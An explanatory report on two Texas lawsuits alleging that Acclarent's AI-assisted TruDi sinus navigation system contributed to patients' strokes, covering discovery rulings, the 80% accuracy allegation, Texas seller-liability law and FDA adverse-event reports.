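Yeary (2024), writing on the Drug and Device Law Blog from the perspective of companies that defend such cases, welcomed the decision. Yeary argued that early discovery would have put all the burden on the manufacturer and given all the benefit to Ralph, and that plaintiffs should have to commit to a lawsuit first. The argument has some merit, because both sides can demand evidence in a lawsuit, so Acclarent could have questioned Ralph and her doctors too. But Yeary overstated the petition's weakness by writing that it contained no factual allegations at all. Walker's narrower criticism was that Ralph had alleged facts about the device but none about why she needed the deposition.

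The counterargument is that a patient under anaesthetic cannot see the surgeon's screen, and a company is unlikely to publish its software tests. An injured patient who can't question the company before suing may have to sue on a suspicion or give up. The Texas approach places some of that burden on patients so that companies and individuals do not have to answer questions before anyone has accused them of anything specific.

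The court directed the trial judge to cancel the order and deny Ralph's petition. It granted mandamus "conditionally", meaning it would issue the formal command only if the trial judge did not comply. In the accompanying judgment, Walker also ordered Ralph to pay the costs of the appeals court proceeding.

The court did not decide whether TruDi was defective, whether its AI contributed to the stroke, or whether Dean had been careless. Walker's statement that Ralph had "already obtained evidence" of defects described what Ralph's lawyer had claimed, and the court did not examine whether those claims were true. Although Acclarent won, the opinion is therefore neither a finding against the device nor proof that it was safe.

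### What Ralph's lawyer claimed about the AI and Dean's records

The hearing put an early version of Ralph's case on the public record, including some statements that call for caution. Her lawyer said Acclarent had added AI "a couple of years before this incident", but the public launch, in autumn 2021, came only about nine months before it.

The lawyer may have been speaking loosely, or counting back from the hearing instead of the operation. The lawyer may also have confused the AI with TruDi V2, which the FDA cleared almost two and a half years before Ralph's surgery, apparently without any AI. Acclarent could also have supplied the AI to some surgeons before announcing it, but nothing in the public record suggests that it did.

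The date matters because the lawyer's argument relied on the order of events. Acclarent added AI, the lawyer said, and "since that time" there had been complaints about surgeons ending up in parts of the sinuses where they should not be. If the lawyer was counting from mid-2020, some of those complaints could have come from before the AI existed. The recall does not establish a link to the AI either, since the lawyer acknowledged that there was little explanation for it.

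Ralph's description of the technology is also open to question. As Walker summarised her position, the device used AI to map the surgeon's position inside the sphenoid sinus and communicate it to him. If the FDA's summaries are complete, AI does not locate the instrument, and Ralph would need a different explanation, such as a wrong label on the scan. The lawyer's remark about "predictive guesses" is closer to what TruSeg does, because software that labels anatomy predicts which structure is which.

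The best-known statement from the hearing, which Reuters quoted, is the lawyer's claim that the surgeon "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Walker's opinion includes the rest of the sentence, "in either instance". Walker does not explain the phrase, which could refer to two moments in Ralph's operation or to two patients. The second reading is possible because Fernihough had her operation in May 2023, before Ralph filed her petition.

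If the lawyer meant two patients, the comparison could help either side. Two strokes after operations with the same navigation system might suggest a fault in the system. But the patients also had the same surgeon, so the cause could equally be how he operated or how his team registered the patients.

It is also unclear what Dean wrote. His notes might record that the screen showed the instrument well away from the artery. If a later scan showed damage at a different spot, that would be direct evidence of a navigation error. The notes might instead describe a routine operation and never mention the carotid, which would be consistent with a surgeon who did not know where his instrument was but would not explain why. The lawyer's summary fits both possibilities, and a protective order keeps the records from the public.

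### The lawsuit in Dallas

The appeals court ruled two weeks before the deadline Ralph's lawyer had given. Ralph sued that year in the 134th District Court of Dallas County (No. DC-24-08801), though the exact filing date is unclear.

In the new case, Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" Dean. Her Rule 202 petition was less definite, naming the device as one of three possible causes. The change does not necessarily mean that she had found new evidence. She had good reason to keep the possibilities open when she was only asking to investigate, but to sue Acclarent she had to allege that it was responsible for something. Acclarent denies the allegations.

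Now that she has sued, Ralph can demand documents from Acclarent and question its representatives without first proving that the benefit outweighs the burden. Acclarent can object to particular requests and demand evidence from her in return. The appeals court's 2024 ruling against her therefore delayed her access to the company's evidence but did not end it. Because of the delay, she had to choose defendants and write her first allegations without Acclarent's testimony.

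Ralph's lawyer had feared that the case would be moved to federal court, but in early 2025 it was in Dallas state court. Defendants can often move a case like this if none of them is from the plaintiff's state, so including a defendant from that state can prevent the move. Reuters did not name the other defendants in Ralph's suit, so it is unclear whether that is why the case was in state court.

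### Getting evidence from Dean

The AI Incident Database lists a motion by Ralph, dated 27 January 2025, to compel discovery from Dean, which can mean documents, testimony or both. The motion describes Dean as a "nonparty", meaning that he was neither suing nor being sued. Lawyers usually file a motion to compel after someone refuses or only partly answers a request for evidence, so there was probably already a dispute over what Dean had to provide.

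Dean could be the most important witness in the case. Even if TruDi's log survives and shows what was on the screen, only he can say what he was relying on. His affidavit from before the lawsuit did not settle the matter, and Ralph's lawyers would have good reason to question him about his dealings with Acclarent, which had paid him as a consultant.

Texas law makes it harder to question a doctor than most other witnesses. Section 74.351 of the state's Civil Practice and Remedies Code applies to health care liability claims, which are broadly claims against a doctor or other health care provider over treatment. The patient must serve a qualified expert's report on each provider being sued within 120 days after that provider answers the suit. The law suspends most discovery until the patient serves the report.

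There are exceptions for information about the patient's health care. A patient can still ask for medical records and other documents, put written questions to a witness, and seek evidence from nonparties under Rule 205, the ordinary procedure for people outside a lawsuit. Texas courts have read this last exception narrowly, so Ralph could not necessarily question Dean just because she had not sued him.

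The Texas Supreme Court held in *In re Jorden* (2008) that a patient investigating a possible claim against health care providers could not use Rule 202 to depose them. The patient had listed the providers as having an interest opposed to hers, so the court did not regard them as true nonparties. This may be why Ralph had an affidavit from Dean, but no deposition, before she sued. Walker also cited *Jorden* in a footnote about the order for Acclarent's communications with Dean, apparently concerned that Ralph could investigate the doctor through a request to the company.

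The Dallas appeals court extended the restriction to lawsuits already under way. *Appellate Court Upholds Chapter 74* (Faust, 2017) describes the case, *In re Sandate*. A mother named Turner had sued a Dallas hospital over the care she received during her son's birth. She wanted to question the doctors and nurses involved to identify others to sue. One of them, Jeffrey Sandate, had treated her but was not a defendant, and he refused to testify. The trial judge ordered him to appear.

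The appeals court reversed the order. Turner had said she wanted the testimony partly to decide whether to sue Sandate, which made him a potential defendant, so she could not avoid the expert report requirement by calling him a nonparty. Trial judges in Dallas County, including the one in Ralph's case, have to follow this ruling.

The reasoning, as Faust recounts it, starts with the Texas legislature's conclusion that questioning health care providers is not worth the expense until an expert has found grounds for a claim. In *Jorden*, the Texas Supreme Court acknowledged that patients have more difficulty pursuing a claim when they cannot get much evidence first, but it also saw a drawback in letting claims proceed before anyone knows whether a doctor did something wrong. Judges used to weigh these concerns case by case, until the legislature took away that discretion.

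*Sandate* may not protect Dean, because Turner was suing a hospital over medical care, whereas the only defendant Reuters named in Ralph's suit is a device company. A claim that a company sold a defective product is not normally a health care liability claim, so the restriction might not apply. It might apply if one of the other defendants is a health care provider.

Ralph may also want Dean only as a witness against Acclarent. She filed the motion 31 months after the operation, and Texas generally allows two years to sue a doctor over medical care, so she could probably no longer add him as a defendant. If so, Dean has less to fear from the lawsuit than Sandate did and looks more like an ordinary nonparty. His lawyers could answer that Acclarent may still blame him for the stroke, which would threaten his reputation even if he never had to pay damages.

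Even if the restriction applies, Ralph could get records of her own treatment. Emails between Dean and Acclarent about developing the AI would be harder to get, because the exceptions cover information related to the patient's health care. She could also try to get copies from Acclarent, which is a party to the case and has to answer ordinary discovery requests.

No ruling on the motion has become public. Reuters, citing court filings, reported on 9 February 2026 that the lawsuit was ongoing. News coverage since then has not mentioned a ruling, a settlement or a trial date.

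## Fernihough v. Acclarent: the federal lawsuit in Fort Worth

Fernihough's lawsuit contains the most detailed public allegations about how Acclarent came to add AI to TruDi. She alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI for marketing, that the company went ahead despite a warning from Dean, and that it accepted a goal of 80% accuracy for part of the technology. Acclarent denies the allegations. A protective order covers the material submitted to support them. The suit was still pending in February 2026.

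### The operation of 19 May 2023

Dean operated on Fernihough almost eleven months after he operated on Ralph. He again used TruDi for a sinuplasty, Reuters reported. Fernihough alleges that one of her carotid arteries "blew" and that blood "was spraying all over", some of it landing on an Acclarent representative who was observing. She had a stroke the same day, according to her suit.

Sudden heavy bleeding, unlike Ralph's delayed stroke, points to a tear through the artery wall. The surgeon has to pack the nose to slow the bleeding while specialists try to seal the artery from inside, and sometimes they can stop the bleeding only by closing the artery completely. Blood loss, a clot or the closure can then cause a stroke. Reuters did not report how doctors treated Fernihough, but in each case the torn artery would be the underlying cause of the stroke, so the dispute is about why it tore.

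"Blew" could mean that an instrument punctured the artery or that an inflating balloon pressed thin bone into it. If the tip had gone deeper than the screen showed, TruDi's display was wrong. If a balloon broke a weak wall while the marker was in the right place, the more likely cause would be the patient's anatomy or where the surgeon chose to inflate the balloon. Reuters did not report which instrument Dean was using when the bleeding began.

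The Acclarent representative could be an important witness. Device companies often send staff to operations to help with the equipment. This person may have seen the screen and may know who registered the patient and whether anyone had switched on TruSeg, the feature that labels anatomy. The representative has a reason to protect Acclarent, but lawyers could check the representative's account against TruDi's log, if it survives.

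### The evidence under the protective order

The order kept Reuters from reading the material that Fernihough submitted, but a judge did not necessarily find the contents sensitive. *Protective Order*, a standard form from the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, where she sued, covers documents, written answers and deposition transcripts that a party designates as confidential. It also applies to people outside the lawsuit who receive a subpoena, as Dean might. If the order in Fernihough's case resembles the form, the parties decided what to label confidential.

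The allegations are specific enough to suggest that they came from a source such as Acclarent's internal documents or Dean himself. But a federal complaint can include factual claims that don't have evidence yet, if it identifies them as such and the lawyer who signs it certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that discovery will probably support them. Without the sealed material, outsiders can't tell which of Fernihough's claims already had support when her lawyers made them.

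### Whether Acclarent added AI for marketing

Fernihough alleges that in 2021 Jeff Hopkins, then Acclarent's president, was pushing to put AI into TruDi "as a marketing tool" so that the company could claim "new and novel technology". Acclarent did use the AI in its marketing. Hopkins called the software "a leap forward" in the launch announcement, which appears in Surgical Robotics Technology's *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology*. The company also said it would present TruDi at two surgeons' conferences in Los Angeles. Its press release is dated 30 September 2021, and the first conference began the next day.

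None of this shows why Acclarent added the AI. Companies advertise useful features as well as useless ones, and Hopkins may have thought the software would help both surgeons and sales. Emails or product plans from before the launch would be much better evidence of his reasons.

Acclarent's publicity also emphasised AI more than its FDA documents did. *Study* (Craven, 2023), a news report for the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, described research that found a similar mismatch at some other device makers, which advertised AI capabilities that did not appear in their 510(k) summaries. Because the mismatch is not unique to Acclarent, it is weak evidence about Hopkins's motive.

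The marketing allegation does little to explain the injury. If the AI was mostly a label for selling the device, it had less opportunity to mislead a surgeon. Fernihough's lawyers call it "purported artificial intelligence", which suggests they doubt it was AI at all, yet they allege that it "caused or exacerbated" TruDi's tendency to be inaccurate and unreliable. Acclarent could have added the feature to increase sales and the feature could also have worked badly, but Fernihough would need separate evidence that it did.

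The word "exacerbated" allows for a problem that existed before the AI. Under that version of the claim, Fernihough would have to show only that the AI made an existing weakness worse, not that it created the navigation error. One of the two Texas suits also claims that TruDi was "arguably safer" before the AI. Reuters did not identify which suit, and it reported no test comparing the system with and without the AI.

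### Dean's alleged warning

Dean was a paid consultant on TruDi. According to Fernihough's suit, Acclarent officials approached Dean about the plan to add AI, and he warned Hopkins and the company "that there were issues that needed to be resolved". Reuters could not establish whether he gave the warning.

Even if he did, how much that matters depends on what the issues were. Companies hire surgeons as consultants partly to find problems, and most products have unresolved issues during development. An email to Hopkins about the software drawing the carotid in the wrong place would be strong evidence that Acclarent knew of a danger, while a complaint about an awkward menu would be very weak evidence. Acclarent may also have fixed whatever Dean raised before it launched the software.

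A message from 2021 would be more convincing evidence than Dean's testimony, which he gave after two of his patients had had strokes, when he had a reason to remember warning the company.

The allegation could also hurt Fernihough's case. If Dean knew of dangerous problems, Acclarent can ask why he used TruDi on her, particularly after Ralph's stroke. He may have believed that Acclarent had fixed the problems, he may not have connected Ralph's stroke with the navigation, or he may have used TruDi without its AI features. The last explanation would protect Dean but weaken Fernihough's central claim. If he relied on equipment he distrusted, a jury could reasonably blame him for part of the harm.

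It is less clear what Acclarent knew about Ralph by then. Her request to question the company came in August 2023, three months after Fernihough's operation, so it could not have alerted Acclarent in time. Dean or the hospital might have told the company earlier, but no public evidence shows they did.

### Lower standards and a hurried launch

Fernihough alleges that Acclarent "lowered its safety standards to rush the new technology to market". To prove that, she would need to identify the earlier standard. The only numerical standard for TruDi in the FDA summaries concerns the displayed position of the instrument. According to Innolitics' copy of the V3 summary, that standard was 2 mm RMS for both V2, which the FDA cleared before the AI launch, and V3, which it cleared afterwards.

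That is evidence against a general lowering of standards for navigation, but it does not rebut an allegation about the AI. TruDi apparently had no automatic labels before TruSeg, so there was no published standard for them that Acclarent could have lowered. The earlier standard would have to be internal, perhaps a target that Acclarent set at the start of the project and later relaxed.

If Acclarent lowered its accuracy target, there should be a record of it. The FDA's quality rules in 2021 required manufacturers to define acceptance criteria for a new design, test the design against them and keep the results in a design history file. That file could show the original target, any change to it and who approved the change. The change might have an innocent explanation, such as engineers replacing one measure of accuracy with a more suitable one. An unexplained reduction shortly before the launch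 would be much more damaging.

The FDA may not have reviewed the target before the software went on sale. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) concerns software version 2.3.1 and lists clearance number K192397, which belongs to V2. Acclarent's manual for version 2.3 includes TruSeg and TruPath, which calculates a route. The recall entry makes it more likely that Acclarent sold the AI features under V2's clearance, although an entry for the whole system might not list every clearance for its parts.

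There is little public evidence about the alleged rush. The October conferences gave Acclarent a commercial reason to be ready by a particular date, but companies often finish the work first and then time the announcement for a conference. Without knowing when the AI project began, or whether engineers shortened or skipped any tests, nobody can tell whether Acclarent hurried.

### What 80% accuracy could mean

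The suit alleges that the goal was "only 80% accuracy for some of this new technology" before Acclarent integrated it into TruDi. Acclarent promised "precise labeling" in its launch announcement but gave no percentage, and the FDA summaries do not include one either.

As worded, the 80% figure is a goal, not a test result. The finished software may have done much better or missed the goal. The figure applies to only "some" of the technology and may have been a milestone for an early version rather than the standard for release. Above all, the quoted passage does not specify what the engineers were measuring.

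The 80% figure could mean the share of labels that were correct. Software that labels ten structures on each scan, including the left and right carotid arteries, would score 80% if it got eight right and two wrong. (It is unknown whether TruSeg labelled the carotids in the version Dean used.) The two errors could be in small air cells far from anything dangerous, or they could be the two carotids on every scan. If each label independently had an 80% chance of being correct, only about 11% of scans would have all ten correct (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

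Developers of segmentation software more often measure how well a labelled shape matches the true one. A common measure is the Dice score:

Dice score = 2 × shared volume ÷ (labelled volume + true volume)

A perfect match scores 100%, and two shapes that do not overlap score zero. The same score can correspond to very different errors in distance, depending on the size of the structure. If a label is the right size but has shifted sideways, a score of 80% corresponds to a shift of about 0.8 mm for an artery 5 mm wide and about 3.2 mm for an eyeball 24 mm across.

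An 80% overlap on the carotid might be respectable, since two experts tracing a thin artery by hand will not draw identical edges, but the mismatch could still matter in surgery. If TruDi were set to sound an alert 3 mm from the labelled artery, and the label were 0.8 mm too far from the instrument, the surgeon would still get a warning, but late, when the tip was 2.2 mm from the real artery. An instrument already in the bone beside the artery would be well inside the alert distance.

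The third possibility is that the figure referred to instrument positions. If the tolerance were 2 mm, 80% accuracy would mean that one reading in five was off by more than 2 mm, with no limit on how far, which would be alarming near the carotid artery. If the tolerance were 1 mm, 80% accuracy would match what the Houston surgeons measured in patients.

This third meaning best fits the plaintiffs' allegation that TruDi misled Dean about where he was. It is also the hardest to reconcile with the FDA summaries, which describe the same tracking method before and after the AI launch. An 80% goal for labels fits what TruSeg does more easily, but it would not show that the marker was in the wrong place, so Fernihough would need to argue that a bad label or a missing alert led Dean to the artery.

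Acclarent's test plan could settle most of these questions, because it should show what the engineers measured, which scans they used, who decided the correct answers and how the software scored on each structure. A separate score for the carotid artery would be more useful than any average. Until those details are public, the 80% figure is not evidence that TruDi gave surgeons wrong directions one time in five, or that it was safe.

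### The federal docket

The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Fernihough v. Acclarent, Inc. et al.* and links to its page on PacerMonitor, a commercial federal docket tracker. Neither the database entry nor Reuters gives the case number, filing date, judge, full list of defendants or schedule, so these details are unconfirmed. The usual two-year limit for filing suit suggests that Fernihough sued by 19 May 2025.

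Reuters described the defendants as Acclarent and several manufacturers, which it did not name. One may be Biosense Webster (Israel), a Johnson & Johnson company that Innolitics' copy of the V2 summary lists as the physical manufacturer. Another may be the unidentified supplier of the AI. The same summary lists Acclarent as the distributor, and Acclarent describes itself that way in court filings. The database entry lists Integra among the alleged developers, but this is the editors' classification, not a list of defendants, and Integra did not own Acclarent until 2024.

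Dean is probably not a defendant. If he and Fernihough are both Texas citizens, as seems likely, suing him would normally have kept the case out of federal court.

The database also lists TruPath, but not TruSeg, among the systems allegedly involved. The entry draws on two news articles. One of them, from Reuters, named TruPath in a caption but described the labelling of anatomy without naming TruSeg. The listing is therefore not evidence that Fernihough blames the route feature.

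The reported legal claims are product liability and negligence, assuming that the Fort Worth suit Mealey's covered on 11 February 2026 is Fernihough's. The two sides in that suit were in a dispute over evidence and may already have begun exchanging it. The claims had not necessarily survived a motion to dismiss, because discovery can go ahead while a judge is considering one.

Fernihough's suit was ongoing on 9 February 2026, according to court filings cited by Reuters. The AI Incident Database's entry, created that June, is based on the February coverage and lists no ruling, settlement or trial date.

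## How Johnson & Johnson, Acclarent and Integra responded

Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi. Public records support much of this claim. Biosense Webster, another Johnson & Johnson company, applied for TruDi's FDA clearances, and its Israeli affiliate physically made the version that the FDA cleared in 2020. The records do not establish who designed the AI software. If Acclarent helped design it, a Texas law that protects sellers might not protect the company.

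### What each company said

Johnson & Johnson referred Reuters' questions about the FDA reports on TruDi to Integra instead of answering them. Johnson & Johnson owned Acclarent when the AI went on sale and when Dean operated on both patients, though companies often refer questions to the buyer after selling a business. The referral also left out Biosense Webster, which Integra did not buy and which was the company most likely to know how TruDi was built.

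Acclarent's denial and its distributor argument, both made in court filings, are compatible. Acclarent wins if the device worked properly, no matter who made it, and can still argue that another company should pay if the device was defective.

Integra told Reuters that the FDA reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during an operation in which something went wrong. Integra is right that such reports do not establish a cause, but it understated what they contain. Most of the reports that described injuries included allegations, which may be mistaken, that TruDi had given surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were.

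Integra also said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi, its AI and any alleged injury. This is a weaker claim than saying that TruDi worked correctly in either operation, and "credible" leaves open the possibility that Integra has seen evidence and rejected it. As Acclarent's owner, Integra may have access to complaint files and software tests that outsiders lack, but Reuters did not report that Integra offered any in support.

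### Who made the navigation system

TruDi descends from Biosense Webster's CARTO ENT System, which the FDA cleared in October 2016. Innolitics' copy of the clearance file lists Biosense Webster's CARTO 3, a system for navigating inside the heart, as a reference device. The file mentions Acclarent only as the brand of a compatible guidewire, which was not included with the system.

The Acclarent ENT Navigation System followed in 2018. Its predicate, the earlier device to which an applicant compares a new one, was the CARTO ENT System. The two have identical accuracy figures in the robot and simulated-use tests, so the 2018 product was probably much the same machine under Acclarent's name.

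Acclarent did apply for clearance of some TruDi accessories itself. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists it as the applicant for a set of suction instruments that work with the system. The main records divide the roles as follows:

| Date | Device or event | Biosense Webster's role | Acclarent's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2016 | CARTO ENT System cleared | Applicant | Brand of a compatible guidewire |
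| 10 March 2018 | Acclarent ENT Navigation System cleared | Applicant, according to the summary | Addressee of the FDA's letter |
| 20 July 2018 | TruDi suction instruments cleared | None listed | Applicant |
| 30 January 2020 | TruDi V2 cleared | Applicant, with its Israeli affiliate as physical manufacturer | Distributor |
| 21 July 2023 | TruDi V3 cleared | Applicant, according to the summary | Addressee of the FDA's letter, care of the Israeli affiliate |
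| 21 September 2023 | Recall begins | Original applicant for the clearance | "Recalling Firm/Manufacturer" |

The records on the navigation system itself fit Acclarent's account fairly well. The most direct evidence is the V2 summary in Innolitics' collection. Biosense Webster submitted it years before either lawsuit, so it was not written to help Acclarent's defense.

Acclarent was more than a distributor for part of the TruDi range. AccessGUDID's *TruDi NAV Suction* entry, in the federal database of device identifiers, also lists Acclarent as the company behind one of the suction instruments. Acclarent's role would matter if either patient blamed an instrument rather than the navigation system. The same applies to the balloon equipment in Ralph's operation, which Walker's opinion said Acclarent manufactured.

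Acclarent and Biosense Webster also worked closely together. An Acclarent employee was the contact person for Biosense Webster's V2 application, and another was the contact for V3. The V3 summary lists Biosense Webster's address in 2023 as the same suite in Irvine, California, that the FDA recall record gives for Acclarent. These facts don't show that the two were legally one company or that Acclarent helped design the product, but it would be unsurprising if its staff had also discussed what the product should do.

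### How a company can recall a device it did not design

Several companies can share the work of bringing a medical device to market. One may write the specifications, another may assemble the device, and a third may sell it under its own brand, train the surgeons and take complaints. The company that applies for clearance may have bought some of the software from a supplier.

When a device has a problem, the seller is often best placed to contact customers because it knows which hospitals have the device. In the 2023 recall, customers received letters telling them to stop using a particular curette with TruDi until they had installed a software update. They had to return a form to a Johnson & Johnson email address. Acclarent could have run this process while engineers at Biosense Webster or a supplier wrote the update.

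The recall record is weak evidence against the distributor claim. Its heading combines "Recalling Firm" and "Manufacturer", so Acclarent, which is listed there, could be either. The FDA gave the cause as "Software Design Change" but did not say who made the change.

### Who designed the AI software

The V2 summary predates the AI launch by 20 months, so it is weaker evidence about the AI than about the rest of TruDi. Even if Biosense Webster made the original system, Acclarent could have developed TruSeg and TruPath to run on it.

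Two things suggest that Acclarent did not develop the AI itself. By mid-2023, according to Innolitics' copy of the V3 summary, Biosense Webster was applying for clearance of changes to the kind of functions that Acclarent marketed as TruSeg and TruPath. Before Ralph sued, Acclarent also offered to name the AI's supplier in an affidavit, which would have been odd if Acclarent were the developer. The supplier could have been Biosense Webster or a company that has never been publicly identified.

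The launch publicity gave a different impression. The announcement published by the medical device trade magazine MPO (2022) called the software Acclarent's "first-ever AI-powered ENT technology" and did not mention Biosense Webster. It also described Acclarent's business as "designing, developing and commercializing" ear, nose and throat devices. That is a standard description of the whole company, and sellers routinely call a product theirs when somebody else made it. The plaintiffs can still ask an Acclarent witness what the company designed or developed for TruDi.

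Acclarent had researchers who could have done such work. When Integra agreed to buy Acclarent, Brusco (2023) reported that Acclarent had research and development sites in Irvine and in Haifa, Israel. Haifa is about 20 km from Yokneam, where the V3 letter lists the address of Biosense Webster's Israeli affiliate. Brusco did not report what the Haifa researchers worked on. If they helped design TruSeg, Acclarent's statement that it only distributed TruDi would be wrong about the part of the system at the centre of both lawsuits.

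### The Texas rule protecting sellers

A company that sells a defective product can be liable for the harm the product causes, even if another company made it. In a case about goods that other businesses sold through Amazon, the Texas Supreme Court limited this liability to companies that gave up ownership of the product at some point on its way to the consumer. A distributor that buys TruDi systems and resells them to hospitals could be liable under this rule.

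Under section 82.003 of the Texas Legislature's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code*, a seller that did not manufacture a product is not liable for harm the product caused unless the injured person proves one of seven exceptions. Texas counts negligence claims as products liability actions, so Ralph and Fernihough probably cannot avoid the rule by accusing Acclarent of carelessness instead of selling a defective product. A federal court hearing claims under Texas law would apply the same rule, so it matters in Fort Worth as well as in Dallas.

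The defence depends on the legal definition of a manufacturer, which includes anyone who designs a product "or any component part thereof" and puts it on the market. If Acclarent designed TruSeg and sold it for use with TruDi, it would probably count as a manufacturer of that component, and the plaintiffs could sue over it without needing an exception.

If Acclarent is only a seller, the plaintiffs have to prove at least one of these:

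| Exception | What could support it here |
|---|---|
| The seller took part in designing the product | The alleged decisions to add AI and accept an 80% accuracy goal |
| The seller altered the product, and the alteration caused the harm | Acclarent adding the AI to a finished system, if it did so |
| The seller installed the product on another product, and the installation caused the harm | Acclarent installing the AI package on hospitals' TruDi workstations, if it did so |
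| The seller had substantial control over a warning or instruction, which was inadequate and caused the harm | The TruDi manual, if Acclarent controlled what went into it |
| The seller made a false factual statement on which the injured person relied, and the harm would have been less or absent if it had been true | Advertising about precise labels and consistent accuracy |
| The seller actually knew of a defect when it supplied the product, and the defect caused the harm | Dean's alleged warning |
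| The manufacturer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction | The manufacturing affiliate's location in Israel |

Fernihough's allegations best fit the exception for taking part in design. Asking a supplier for AI because it would help sales might not qualify. Deciding how accurate the software had to be looks much more like design, because engineers build and test a product against such targets. If Acclarent's managers set the 80% goal, as she alleges, its claim to have been only a distributor would be hard to maintain, but the allegation would fit that claim if Biosense Webster or the AI supplier set the goal and Acclarent only learned of it.

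The design exception also helps the plaintiffs because it requires only that the seller took part in the design. Several of the other exceptions would require them to connect the harm to the seller's own act, such as an alteration or an inadequate warning. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that TruDi was defective and injured them, as in any product case.

The exception for known defects is harder to use. Fernihough alleges that Acclarent "knew or should have known" the AI made TruDi unreliable, but the statute requires actual knowledge, so proving that the company should have known is not enough. She would have to show that the issues Dean allegedly raised amounted to a defect, that the defect still existed when Acclarent supplied the product, and that it caused her injury. The timing could also be disputed, because a hospital may have received its TruDi system before the AI existed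 and the AI software later. A court would then have to decide which delivery counts.

Acclarent's advertising is unlikely to help the plaintiffs much under this law, because they must have relied on the statements themselves, and patients seldom read announcements about surgical software. Lawyers could argue that a patient relies on such claims through the surgeon, but the wording of the statute makes this difficult. "Precise labeling" is also vague enough for Acclarent to call it promotion rather than a statement of fact. The manual's 2 mm accuracy figure is more specific, but Dean, not the patient, would have relied on it.

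The exception about jurisdiction depends on whom the plaintiffs have sued. A foreign manufacturer can argue that it has too little connection with Texas to be sued there. Under the statute, if a manufacturer from outside Texas is served through the Texas secretary of state and never responds, the court must treat it as outside its jurisdiction unless the seller can bring it into the case. Fernihough has sued several manufacturers. If Biosense Webster is one of them and has answered the lawsuit, this exception probably won't apply.

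A claim about something Acclarent's staff did might fall outside the protection, because section 82.003 covers harm caused by the product. For example, if the Acclarent representative at Fernihough's operation had given Dean bad advice about the display, that advice could be a separate cause of injury. Reuters reported no such allegation.

### Who might have to pay

If the distributor argument succeeds, Johnson & Johnson could have to pay. Under section 82.002, a manufacturer must cover a seller's losses in a product case, including reasonable legal fees and damages. The duty applies however the case ends, but it excludes losses caused by the seller's own negligence or misconduct. If a court found that Biosense Webster was TruDi's manufacturer and Acclarent an innocent seller, Biosense Webster would owe Acclarent these costs. This gives the two former sister companies a reason to disagree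 about who designed the AI, although a contract between them may already settle who pays.

Integra agreed to pay Ethicon $275 million in cash for Acclarent, plus $5 million if the business met certain regulatory milestones, according to Integra LifeSciences (2023). The cash price was two and a half times Acclarent's 2022 sales, which Brusco put at $110 million.

Integra agreed to buy Acclarent itself, not only its products. A company sold this way normally keeps its existing liabilities, so the sale did not free Acclarent from claims over surgeries in 2022 and 2023. Integra does not automatically become liable for those claims, because the law treats a parent company and its subsidiary as separate. But any damages Acclarent had to pay would reduce the value of what Integra bought.

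Buyers usually ask the seller to cover some claims from before the sale. The announced price does not show whether Ethicon agreed to do this for TruDi. Ralph had gone to court about four months before the agreement, so Integra could have learned of her possible claim and negotiated over it. Fernihough had also had her operation by then, but it is unclear whether she had contacted Acclarent.

Integra has described its legal exposure in broad terms in its securities filings. The *Commitments and Contingencies* note in its accounts refers to product liability and other actions arising in the ordinary course of business, some of which Integra has settled. That wording could include the TruDi suits, but it does not indicate what Integra expects them to cost.

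Integra LifeSciences' annual report for 2024 (*Form 10-K*) lists Israel among the locations of the company's key manufacturing and research facilities. If these include Acclarent's Haifa site, Integra may now employ people who worked on TruDi and hold some of their records. Biosense Webster's own files would have stayed with Johnson & Johnson. The plaintiffs may therefore need evidence from both companies to find out who designed the software.

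### The payments to the surgeon

Acclarent's dealings with Dean could also help show whether the company took part in the design. Reuters found that Dean received more than $550,000 in consulting fees, or about $50,000 a year. Roughly a quarter of the total, at least $135,000, related to TruDi. The fees are not improper in themselves, since device companies often pay surgeons for advice. Charles Ebert, another paid consultant, praised TruDi in the AI launch announcement, which disclosed the relationship in a note.

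If Dean has received only meals since Integra bought Acclarent, as Integra says, then Acclarent paid his consulting fees while Johnson & Johnson owned it. Integra would then not be responsible for the payments, but that does not explain what Dean did for the money. Dean's lawyer gave patient privacy as one of two reasons for not commenting. Privacy would limit what Dean could say about the operations but would not obviously prevent him from describing his consulting. The litigation is a more likely reason for his silence about that.

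The plaintiffs can cite the payments to argue that Dean is biased if he defends TruDi, or more credible if he blames a company that paid him for years. Acclarent can argue that a paid TruDi consultant should have known the system's limits better than most surgeons, which could increase Dean's share of the fault.

The $135,000 Acclarent paid Dean may be most useful as evidence about the company's role. The plaintiffs could argue that Acclarent was helping to design TruDi if it paid him to comment on prototypes or test the AI before launch. Paying him to train other surgeons or speak at conferences would fit a distributor's business. His consulting contracts and invoices should show which work he did.

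## What FDA reports, a recall and surgical data show about the cause

After Acclarent added AI to TruDi, the FDA received reports of problems with it about nine times as often as before. The increase does not establish that the AI injured anyone, because there are no public figures on how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi in either period. A 2023 recall shows that a change in TruDi's software could make the screen show an instrument in the wrong place. But that recall concerned a curette, a scraping instrument, and Ralph and Fernihough both had balloon operations.

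### Reports before and after the AI

TruDi had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent added the AI. Reuters found that the FDA had by then received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least 10 people suffered injuries between late 2021 and November 2025. All of these reports are unconfirmed.

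Cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid that surrounds the brain, reportedly leaked from one patient's nose. In another case, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the skull by mistake. Two patients, Ralph and Fernihough, reportedly had strokes after injuries to a major artery.

Eight reports in three years is about 2.7 a year. If the later 100 cover the four years to November 2025, they average 25 a year, a little more than nine times as many. But this is a rate per year, not per operation. If surgeons used TruDi more often, the number of reports would rise even if the system were as reliable as before:

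| Growth in the use of TruDi | Reports per operation, compared with before the AI |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4 times as many |
| Threefold | 3.1 times as many |
| Fivefold | 1.9 times as many |
| A little over ninefold | No change |

Fivefold growth would not be surprising, because the product was new at the start of the earlier period and few hospitals owned it. That period also included 2020, when the pandemic led hospitals to postpone many non-urgent operations.

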